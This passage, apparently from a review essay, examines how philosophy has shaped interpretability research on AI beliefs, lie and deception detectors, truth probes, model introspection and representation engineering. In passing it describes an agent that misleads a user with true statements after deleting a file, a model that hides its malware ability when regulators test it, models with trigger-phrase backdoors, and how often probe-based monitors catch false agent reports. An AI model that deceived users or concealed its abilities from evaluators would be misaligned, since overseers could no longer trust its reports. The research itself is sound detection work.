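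| Sparse autoencoders | Produce an open-ended list of active features | Mostly concepts, with no reliable way to tell how they combine |
| A model's written reasoning | Already consists of sentences, sometimes including goals | Often inaccurate and incomplete as an account of the internal process |

Causal tracing also shows how fragile such "beliefs" can be. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". One of the more promising methods in Chalmers's review uses one probe for names, another for countries, and a third to match them. Together, the probes can read statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activity, but only for a narrow range of statements.

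Some philosophers argue that AI systems don't have beliefs because they lack minds or consciousness. Chalmers tries to avoid this dispute by proposing "generalised" attitudes that require neither. A thermostat has a goal temperature and a representation of the current one, and these can help explain what it does even if it has no mind. He also accepts that "belief" and "desire" are crude everyday terms that researchers may need to replace with more precise ones.

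A harder problem is that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit a person equally well, as W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson argued. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, applies this to thought logging. If the evidence fits more than one set of attitudes, there is no unique log to recover, and what researchers write down will depend partly on their own prior choices. Davidson allowed the interpreter only behaviour as evidence. Chalmers builds on a proposal by David Lewis that allows every physical fact about the person, and AI researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about a network. This additional evidence should exclude many rival interpretations, but nothing guarantees that only one will remain. The remaining interpretations might all predict the same behaviour, so that a developer could use any of them to anticipate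 what the model will do, but they could still differ on whether it had lied.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, question attempts to match internal patterns to beliefs, desires and intentions. They consider the methods too fragile for this and would start from behaviour, testing it severely across many realistic settings and using mechanistic tools as part of the analysis. Barez and colleagues distinguish mechanistic interpretability from behavioural interpretability, which treats the model as a black box, but this proposal combines the two. Kästner and Crook give the usual reason for not relying on behaviour: nobody can test a model on every input it might meet. That is a reason to study the model's internals as well as its behaviour, which Friedman and Duede accept. For goals in particular, starting with behaviour seems more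 practical at present, since none of the methods in Chalmers's review identifies goals reliably.

### What would a lie detector have to find?

Safety researchers hope to catch a model deceiving people even when its behaviour looks normal. Williams and colleagues take their definitions of lying and deceiving from the standard philosophical literature. *Lying* is typically defined as making a false statement to someone without believing it to be true. *Deceiving* is intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. A footballer who feints to the left deceives without saying anything, and leaving something out of a conversation can also deceive. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes can involve false statements without being lies.

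Suppose an AI coding agent accidentally deletes a file, and the user asks if everything is all right. If the agent replies "No files are missing", a detector can call this a lie only after establishing that the agent does not believe the statement and that it is making an assertion rather than playing a part. The agent might instead reply "All the tests pass", which is true, to stop the user from looking further. Comparing the agent's beliefs with its words would then reveal nothing wrong, so a detector would have to find the agent's intention to make the user believe something false. Whether the user comes to believe it is not a fact about the model's internals.

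Much of the research so far is about detecting lies. Early studies trained probes to read from a model's activity whether a statement was true, and described the result as the model's belief. Philosophers objected that a belief must also drive behaviour. Even a perfect belief detector would miss deception that involves no lie. Detecting deception in general requires reading the model's intentions, and is probably further off than detecting lies.

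One way around the difficulty is to define deception by its effects. A model that keeps giving answers that users predictably misunderstand could then be called deceptive, whatever goes on inside it. Williams and colleagues reply that the case for detecting deception from a model's internals depends on the richer definition, because a purely behavioural one would give little reason to look inside the model.

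They also argue that finding such a circuit would not settle what developers should do about it. They imagine three circuits. The first detects when regulators are testing the model and hides its ability to write malware. The second withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from users who report sharp chest pain and trouble breathing, and tells them to seek emergency care. An interpretability tool might flag all three, because each conceals information the model has, but only the first looks like a clear candidate for removal. They suggest using ethics to assess such cases, by asking how much the concealment harms the other person, whether that person has a right to the information, whether protecting the person can justify the concealment, and what the two sides have come to expect of each other.

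The example illustrates the value of definitions better than the value of ethics. Refusing to give an address need not cause a false belief, so the second circuit may not be deceptive by the standard definition. The same is true of the third if it openly declines to diagnose. The definition therefore largely settles which circuits are deceptive before anyone weighs harms and rights. Ethical questions remain, but they would be the same if developers had discovered the behaviour by talking to the model.

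### Can interpretability researchers do the philosophy themselves?

Williams and colleagues reply to six objections to their proposal. They agree that armchair theorising is a fair worry about some philosophy, but point to philosophers who have tried to replicate interpretability experiments. They also concede that philosophers lack technical knowledge, but think this is becoming less of a problem because a growing number have training in computer science or neuroscience. In reply to critics who want proof that philosophy helps, they cite influential work on causal abstraction, which draws on philosophical theories of causation, and recent research on introspection in language models. Other critics say the field already engages with philosophy, but Williams and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions. They answer the charge that the proposal is vague with practical recommendations.

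The reply about proof is weaker than it looks, because a citation does not show that the cited work made a difference. The most serious objection is that interpretability researchers can do whatever philosophy they need without philosophers.

In their post, the DeepMind researcher argues against the "strong feature hypothesis", the view that a large enough catalogue of simple, understandable features would completely describe a model. They give the example of a program that repeats a step and counts the repetitions. The counter has a clear role, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at which texts activate it could not work out what it was for. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the researcher argues that a feature's meaning lies in its use in the network.

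Another argument, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system must be able to do some tasks without any explicit statement of the rule. Dennett calls this tacit representation. A chess player may picture the board internally, but choosing a move on the inner board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. If every such choice needed a further inner picture, the explanation would never end. A network could therefore play knights correctly without a feature for how knights move. If a model's goals are tacit in this sense, a search for a "goal feature" could find nothing even though the model pursues a goal. This would also be a problem for thought logging.

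The author later wrote that the field had moved away from the strong feature hypothesis, but that the post was "probably mostly not" the reason. The disappointing practical results that led the DeepMind team to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders seem to have done more to change researchers' minds than a colleague's philosophical argument. There is little reason to think an outsider would have persuaded them sooner.

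The case shows that an insider can do useful philosophy. The author knew the assumptions that guided everyday work, including unstated ones, and could explain the problem in terms colleagues understood. But the main ideas came from philosophers, and the author describes the argument about tacit representation as "far from entirely novel". The author also concluded in hindsight that the threat of an endless regress had probably always been fatal to the most ambitious versions of the hypothesis. By the time the post appeared, the field had put a large share of its people and money into finding features. Williams and colleagues say that working with philosophers reduces the risk of repeating existing work, and here it might at least have brought up the objection earlier.

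Philosophers and AI researchers have also divided the work in other ways. Olah's team studied networks empirically, much as a biologist would, several years before Kästner and Crook described its method in philosophical terms. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and an independent researcher, who thank the philosophers Nick Shea and Barnaby Crook, among others, for helpful conversations. In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, Jang would like philosophers to engage more closely with AI research, as Lucie Laplane has with cancer research and Thomas Pradeu has with immunology.

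Outside philosophers can probably help most with mistakes that an experiment would not expose. For example, a team that treats a lie detector as a deception detector may test it only on false statements. The detector would then score well, and the results would not reveal that it misses deception that uses true statements.

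## Has philosophical criticism changed any experiments?

Williams and colleagues cite two lines of research as evidence that philosophy can improve experiments on language models. In one, researchers try to read a model's beliefs from its activations. In the other, they test whether models can report on their own internal states. In both, machine learning researchers published a result, philosophers objected to the interpretation, and later experiments took account of the objection. It is harder to establish how much of the improvement was due to the philosophers.

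### Reading truth from activations

A language model probably needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true, because a sentence's truth affects what text is likely to follow. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a text is likely to correct a misconception. Azaria and Mitchell looked for this record in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and ran them through two models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained a small neural network as a probe on the activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for the other. When they showed the first model a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether sentences were true, it was right only about 54% of the time.

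Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two statements, one for each answer. A probe reads the activations and gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

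(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared sum is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80% on that model. It looked as if a probe could recover what a model knew even when the model gave a different answer.

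### The philosophers' retest

The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann rebuilt both methods for a larger model, LLaMA 30b. As Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) report in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the probes trained on labelled sentences at first did about as well as before. They then added "not" to the sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They chose negation because formal theories of belief assume that anyone with a degree of belief in a statement also has one in its negation. The ranges below cover three layers of the model:

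| Topic | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after training on negations from the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the sentences were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The last column is the most damaging, because those probes had also trained on the original, unnegated versions of the test sentences. What they had learned correlated with truth in simple sentences but not in sentences with an added "not".

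CCS did no better than chance, with 50% to 57% accuracy, even though training had made the quantity above very small. In two of the three layers, the probe had learned which sentence of each pair contained the negation. In the last layer, it gave an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without "not" and 0.04 to sentences with it. Burns and colleagues had foreseen this shortcut and adjusted the activations to hide the difference, but the same adjustment did not work here.

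Better data might repair these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that two problems would remain. First, people can only label sentences whose truth is settled. On such sentences, "true" coincides with properties such as "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community", and a probe for any of these would score just as well. Second, CCS needs no labels, but its consistency requirement cannot single out truth, because the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it lacks this property also add up to 1.

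The other problem is that a probe may extract accurate information that the model does not act on. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what the uncle believes, since he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe's output counts as the model's belief only if the model uses the representation in the right way.

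### Harding's tests for representation

Levinstein and Herrmann took this requirement from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, published the same year, which sets out three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. Two of them, *information* and *use*, correspond to the principles that Chalmers describes. The third, *misrepresentation*, requires that the pattern be able to represent the property incorrectly.

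A successful probe is enough to show information. To test for use, the researcher changes the activity so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain. If h is the activity, a(h) the activity after the change and g any such probe, the condition is

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Probes for other properties must give roughly the same answers as before. If the system's output now gets worse, the system was using the information.

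As an example of misrepresentation, Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If the model does so because it mistakes "waltzes" for a verb, then changing its activity to indicate a noun should make it accept the sentence. Giulianelli and colleagues had done something similar in 2018, when they corrected a network's record of whether a subject was singular or plural.

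Harding uses these conditions to criticise iterative nullspace projection, a method that NLP researchers introduced in 2020. In this method, a researcher trains a linear probe for a property and removes from the model's activity everything the probe relies on. The researcher then trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats the process until no linear probe succeeds. If the model does worse afterwards, it seems to have been using the property.

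Harding sees two flaws in this method. First, a non-linear probe can still recover the property, so unchanged performance does not prove that the model did not use it. Second, the directions that carry one property often overlap with those that carry others. If removing information about nouns also damages information about verbs, a drop in performance does not show which of the two mattered. The method makes such damage more likely because it removes all the linear information, when reducing it would be enough for the test. Harding recommends checking for damage with probes for the other properties. Researchers can also compare the damage with the effect of a random change of similar size, a control that NLP researchers had already used in 2020.

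Harding's account has critics within philosophy. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that the account ties representation to one task at a time, which makes it less useful for explaining a model's behaviour in general. The paper also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still help a model succeed at a particular task.

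### New datasets and interventions

In October 2023, Marks and Tegmark returned to the question in *The Geometry of Truth*, using LLaMA-2 models. They cite Levinstein and Herrmann as the reason for adding negated statements, and statements joined by "and" or "or", to their datasets. They kept to simple sentences, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", which the models were very likely to judge correctly. For comparison, they built a set of non-factual texts with probable or improbable endings, because a probe might detect likely text instead of true text.

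Training on statements together with their opposites made the probes more accurate on other datasets, including other negated sentences. Larger models also gave better results. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" lay along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" lay along the opposite one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds lay along the same direction.

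Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models used what the probes had found. They first used activation patching to locate the relevant activity, which lay mostly at the end of each statement. Next they took the average activity for true statements, subtracted the average for false ones, and added the difference to the model's activity while it judged a false statement. They measured the effect as

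effect = (S − F) / (T − F)

where each letter stands for the average probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". F is the value for false statements, T for true ones, and S for false ones after the change. A score of 0 means that nothing happened, and a score of 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones.

In the smaller of these two models, a direction learned from sentences about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements about Spanish words look true, and 0.97 for the reverse. Directions from an ordinary trained probe classified the sentences about as accurately but scored only 0.33 and 0.52, so classification accuracy is a poor guide to which direction a model uses.

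One result shows why Harding wanted to control for other properties. The direction that separated probable from improbable text, found using data with no true or false statements, scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are highly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish sentences. The truth directions had stronger effects, but an effect on the answer does not by itself prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also accept that they cannot use their simple statements to distinguish truth from being commonly believed or verifiable, a point they credit to Levinstein and Herrmann.

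A later paper, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), suggests how such a direction could form. The researchers trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict the next statement. This supports Azaria and Mitchell's reasoning that keeping track of whether statements are true is useful for prediction.

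### Four criteria for belief

The philosophers then turned their criticisms into a positive account. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that an internal representation is like a belief to the extent that it meets four criteria:

1. *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Otherwise it could not help explain why the model performs well.
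2. *Coherence*: it gives consistent answers when someone rephrases, negates or combines sentences. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
3. *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
4. *Use*: it guides what the model does.

Azaria and Mitchell relied only on accuracy, and Burns and colleagues only on a form of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein use the negation results to argue that neither is sufficient. The criteria also describe Marks and Tegmark's finding more exactly. The smaller model's representation is not coherent, because its direction flips between "larger than" and "smaller than", so the 70-billion-parameter model comes closer to having beliefs about size.

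Herrmann and Levinstein prefer looking inside a model because its behaviour offers little evidence of what it believes. They note that economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model cannot collect winnings. Some machine learning researchers have nonetheless used behaviour to test for coherence. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models say what they believe, asks a model several related questions and treats its answer as a belief only if it is consistent. It supports the idea that models can have beliefs by citing a paper Levinstein co-wrote.

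### Lie detection by probes in 2026

Researchers still lack a reliable lie detector. The main obstacle is now finding cases where a model certainly believes the opposite of what it says. Two Google researchers, Smith and Chughtai (2025), use the example of models trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. Such a model might be deceiving people strategically or just showing a conditioned reflex. Telling these apart requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals. They think such claims are difficult at best, and that at worst the evidence may not settle them. They cite Levinstein and Herrmann for earlier discussion of the problem.

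Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to solve this problem by building suitable test cases. According to a LessWrong summary of the paper, most existing models trained to lie did not verifiably hold the relevant belief. Cooney therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and confirmed that they also acted on it in new tasks. Cooney also tested 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that had only been instructed or incentivized to lie.

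When prompts caused the lying, all four detectors in the study did better on more capable models. On the models trained to lie, both activation probes and the detector based on the probabilities of the model's answers did much worse. The fourth detector, a second model that read the written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (0.5 is chance), partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed in that reasoning. The study concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

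Role play is also a problem for lie detectors, because it does not count as lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts, and reports failures. It also notes that some probes presented as deception detectors were in effect trained to detect lies. The difference matters because some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. Berger (2026), who works in a philosophy department, found this by testing three open models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

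Probes can still be useful as one source of evidence. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that they detect sabotage, as well as deception that a model does not mention in its reasoning. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false reports by AI agents scored 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it caught only 56.8% of false reports when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral steps, and 18.9% when they allowed them on 1%. A developer monitoring millions of steps would need a very low false-alarm rate, so 18.9% is probably closer to what a monitor would catch in practice.

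The agents in this test ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe measured the activity of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of what they had done. The probe therefore measured what GLM-4.7-Flash had encoded about Gemini's behaviour, not Gemini's beliefs. That may be enough for monitoring, so a probe can work as a detector without meeting the philosophers' standard for belief.

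### Can a model observe its own states?

The research on introspection began with studies in 2022 that asked models about themselves and scored the accuracy of their answers. Williams and colleagues point out that an accurate answer need not come from introspection. A model's training data may include a great deal about language models, so the model could say that it is bad at long multiplication just as it could say so of any other model. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long drew attention to this problem and proposed evaluations to control for it. The question is whether a model has *privileged access*, meaning a way to learn facts about itself that an outside observer lacks.

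According to Williams and colleagues, Long's proposals led to a collaboration with interpretability researchers, which produced *Looking Inward* (2024). The researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to make the same predictions from records of how the first behaves. If the first model predicts itself better, it seems to have information that is not in the records. The researchers reported such an advantage and took it as evidence of introspection.

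*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two doubts. The models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection, so the result may be weak evidence about models without it. Also, two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make each better suited to predicting its own outputs, even without introspection.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided the comparison between models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025). Lindsey added a pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's activations. The model had been told that someone might inject "thoughts", and had to say whether it noticed one and what it was about. On control trials, Lindsey injected nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought at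 once, before the concept could have influenced anything it had written, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injections, with almost no false alarms, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up that Lindsey co-wrote.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen and Llama families in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They also found substantial detection, and neither model reported an injection in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). In the middle layers, an injection often raised the odds of "yes" over "no" to between 10 and 1,000 times their level in the control trials, though later layers suppressed the signal. But the models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, often "apple". Lederman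 and Mahowald conclude that this kind of introspection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the model can detect that something has happened to its internal state without having access to what it was.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the follow-up from Lindsey's side, largely accepts this. It describes their results as evidence that detecting an injection and identifying the concept depend on separate mechanisms. It also relays an argument that detection is the more important result, because injecting "apple" could make a model say "apple" without any introspection but has no obvious connection to the idea of tampering. A 2026 paper by Fornasiere and colleagues, listed in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), further supports the content-agnostic reading. It reports that models recognise random noise in their activations, even though such noise has no content to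 identify.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. The researchers injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers also revealed more about which of nine concepts they had injected, rising from 0.61 to 1.05 bits of information. Perfect identification would give about 3.2 bits if the nine concepts were equally common, so the model had some access to the injected content, but far from full access.

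### What did the philosophers add?

The clearest effect on an experiment is in the datasets of Marks and Tegmark, who say they followed Levinstein and Herrmann in adding negations and combined statements. The philosophers probably sped up a correction that had already begun, and machine learning researchers might well have found the same weakness without them. Testing a classifier on new kinds of data is standard practice, and Burns and colleagues had already built their method around negation. Criticism of CCS was also coming from inside the field. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) cites a critique from May 2023, the month before Levinstein and Herrmann finished theirs.

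The philosophers' influence on the interventions is less certain. Williams and colleagues present the interventions as part of the response to Levinstein and Herrmann, who had insisted that a belief must drive behaviour. But Marks and Tegmark cite machine learning and NLP papers from 2020 onwards for their causal methods, along with a 2023 study that had already shifted a model's activity along truth directions. The philosophers gave a good reason for running such tests, but the field was already running them.

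Ordinary controls could not have supplied the argument that truth coincides with other properties on any data people can label. A dataset of popular misconceptions would separate truth from common belief, but not from what scientists accept, because the labels are based on what scientists accept. This argument changed how Marks and Tegmark described their result more than how they obtained it. It still matters in practice, because developers most want to know what a model believes on questions that nobody has settled. The argument has also lasted. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* was still citing Levinstein and Herrmann's paper in November 2026.

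The introspection research is stronger evidence that philosophical criticism has changed experiments. Comparing a model with an outside observer is a simple control, but researchers had no reason to run it if they only wanted to know whether the model's answers were accurate. The distinction between access and inference gave them a reason, and Long was involved from the proposal to the experiment. Lederman and Mahowald's contribution was only partly new. Lindsey had already treated detecting an injection and naming the concept as separate steps, and had warned that the model might be making up the rest of its answer. Lederman and Mahowald added evidence of how often models do one without the other, and stated the implications clearly.

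Williams and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions. They chose these two to persuade interpretability researchers to work with philosophers, so the examples are likely to be among the best available. Nobody has counted the philosophical criticisms that had no effect on experiments, so we cannot estimate how often such criticism changes one.

The philosophers involved were also unusual in running experiments themselves. Levinstein and Herrmann wrote their own code, used Azaria and Mitchell's code and data, and ran their experiments on computers belonging to the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Part of their funding came from Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which also support AI safety research. Lederman worked with a linguist and repeated Lindsey's experiment before criticising its interpretation. These cases are good evidence that philosophers can influence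 experiments when they are able to run or help design them, but much weaker evidence that they can do so by commenting alone.

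## Does complexity science show that studying circuits is the wrong approach?

The philosophers who criticise interpretability mostly want its researchers to describe and test their findings more carefully. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to the aim itself. In their view, a large model is the wrong kind of system to explain through circuits, and the sciences that study complex systems show why. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

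1. Neural networks are complex systems. They have huge numbers of parts with weak, nonlinear connections, and they show properties that a small group of the same parts would not have.
2. Scientists understand complex systems through high-level regularities. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.
3. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out rare cases, and rare cases are often where the danger lies.
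4. Researchers should therefore work from the top down, starting with a model's high-level characteristics, and put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability.

The third premise depends on a comparison of sizes. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would be about a billion times smaller than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott think if such an explanation existed, developers could probably have built a far smaller model to do the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

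They also point to the field's record, which they consider very poor. Hendrycks has a stake in the question because he co-wrote the paper that introduced the alternative they recommend.

### Representation engineering

That alternative is representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons rather than the connections between individual ones. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) takes this contrast from neuroscience, where one tradition explains thought through circuits of neurons and another through the activity of whole populations.

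To find how a model represents a concept such as truthfulness, a researcher goes through three steps:

1. Write a template that asks the model how much truthfulness a statement contains, and fill it with different statements. Between 5 and 128 are usually enough.
2. Run the model on each one and record its activity at the last token, just before it would answer.
3. Pair up the recordings, subtract one from the other in each pair, and find the direction along which these differences vary most. This direction is the *reading vector*, v.

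A new statement's truthfulness score is R·v, where R is the model's activity on that statement. The researcher can find the direction without labels, but needs a few to decide which end of it means "true" and which layer to use. For a process such as lying, the researcher compares the model's activity when it is told to lie with its activity when it is told to be honest.

The same vector can then change what the model does:

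| Operation | New activity |
|---|---|
| Strengthen or weaken the concept | R + v or R − v |
| Amplify whichever way the model already leans | R + sign(R·v) v |
| Remove the concept | R − (R·v / ‖v‖²) v |

Zou and colleagues tested reading vectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of questions that three sizes of the model LLaMA-2-Chat got right, with a range for vectors from three different sets of examples:

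| Parameters | Answer the model finds most probable | Model rates the truth of each answer | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

The vectors did best in almost every comparison. But in the two larger models, most of the gain came from asking the question differently, which requires no access to the model's internals. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often give answers they know to be wrong, and call this dishonesty. That is a claim about belief, so it faces the objection that Levinstein and Herrmann raised against other truth probes: the direction may track something that usually accompanies truth, such as expert acceptance.

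Representation engineering is also closer to circuit research than the contrast suggests. Zou and colleagues accept that a reading vector shows only a correlation until someone manipulates, removes or restores the activity and observes the effect. Circuit researchers use the same kinds of test. The features sparse autoencoders find are directions across many neurons too. The main difference is that representation engineers start with a concept they choose and do not try to explain how the model computes it.

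### The weather and the brain

Few people dispute that neural networks are complex systems, but it does not follow that researchers should avoid looking for mechanisms in them. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that biologists do not start from subatomic particles, but biologists do study cells, proteins and organs. Williams and colleagues reply to the charge that mechanistic interpretability is "reductionist" by arguing that mechanisms exist at many levels and the lower ones are no more real than the higher ones, so a researcher can look for them without reducing everything to the smallest parts. This answers the objection in principle, but it does not show that anyone has found a level at which the mechanisms of a large model are simple enough to be useful.

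The comparison with weather is weaker than it looks. Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because physicists already know which bulk quantities to track, and because the molecules are more or less interchangeable. Krakauer and colleagues call systems of this kind, in which simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour, "knowledge-out". Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb a lot of structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts each weight in a network individually, so swapping two weights could change a model's answer. Averaging over the parts may therefore discard some of what the model has learned. High-level variables could still exist, but researchers would have to find them and show that they predict the system's behaviour.

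The brain is a closer match to a neural network, but it is much harder to study. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the differences. A neuroscientist can record only some neurons, for a limited time, in an animal whose brain differs from every other. Someone studying a network can record every neuron on millions of inputs, read the strength of every connection, switch off or edit any part, and share an exact copy with colleagues. There may also be far less to study. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, whereas the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct ones. Psychologists work at a high level partly because they lack this access, so their practice is weak evidence about how to study a system that allows it.

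Full access does not guarantee understanding, however. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the exchange of methods between neuroscience and machine learning, describes mathematical results showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Twenty components have about a million possible combinations to switch off, and forty have about a trillion. Even approximate understanding can be intractable in this way. Experiments can also mislead researchers about where in a network a function is located. These results are a serious problem for anyone who hopes for a complete account of a large model, but they do not rule out finding particular circuits. The worst case may not be typical, and researchers have already found some circuits.

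In one argument based on neural networks themselves, Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep much of their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. Zou and colleagues consider such findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. But a model can keep much of its overall behaviour and still lose a specific ability. For example, small attention-only models lose almost all the benefit of earlier text when researchers remove their induction heads. The argument is stronger for larger models, which seem to have more backup routes.

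### Does a useful explanation have to cover the whole model?

The comparison between a terabyte and a paragraph assumes the paragraph has to explain everything the model does, but most circuit research explains one behaviour at a time. The two-head account of "ABABA" is short because it leaves out nearly everything else the model does, so its success does not imply that developers could shrink the whole model.

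Partial knowledge can also be useful for safety. In Wiblin's summary of his interview with Neel Nanda, detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, "should help us muddle through" if other techniques fill the gaps. For example, a developer does not need to understand how a model writes poetry to find out whether it recognises that it is being tested.

The worry about rare cases is more serious. A monitor that works on ordinary inputs may fail on the unusual one that leads to disaster, and an explanation of typical behaviour can't rule this out. For this sort of reason, Kästner and Crook think safety requires researchers to understand how systems work as a whole. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument counts most heavily against that ambition, and Anthropic's own circuit researchers have given the argument some support. In a 2025 study that Krakauer and colleagues quote, they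 reported "massive complexity" behind a model's responses even in fairly simple contexts, and concluded that a faithful description apparently needs an overwhelmingly large causal graph.

But if losing rare cases is a reason to give up on circuits, it is also a reason to distrust representation engineering. A reading vector reduces a concept to a single direction, which simplifies far more than most circuits do. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that adding the vector pushes the model the same way whatever the input. They get better control by running the model on two contrasting prompts for each input and using the difference between the two runs, but this takes more computation and still does not show what will happen on an input nobody has tried.

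### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with a list of disappointments. In a 2023 study, researchers spent months finding neurons involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, but those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The list also includes saliency maps, which is odd because Olah adopted the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish his work from them. The most recent example on the list is the strongest.

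In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They expected that a probe using only a few autoencoder entries would pick out the important concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training data. They therefore expected it to work better on unfamiliar requests than an ordinary linear probe, which can use all of the model's activity.

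They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards, to some harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. The final test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen.

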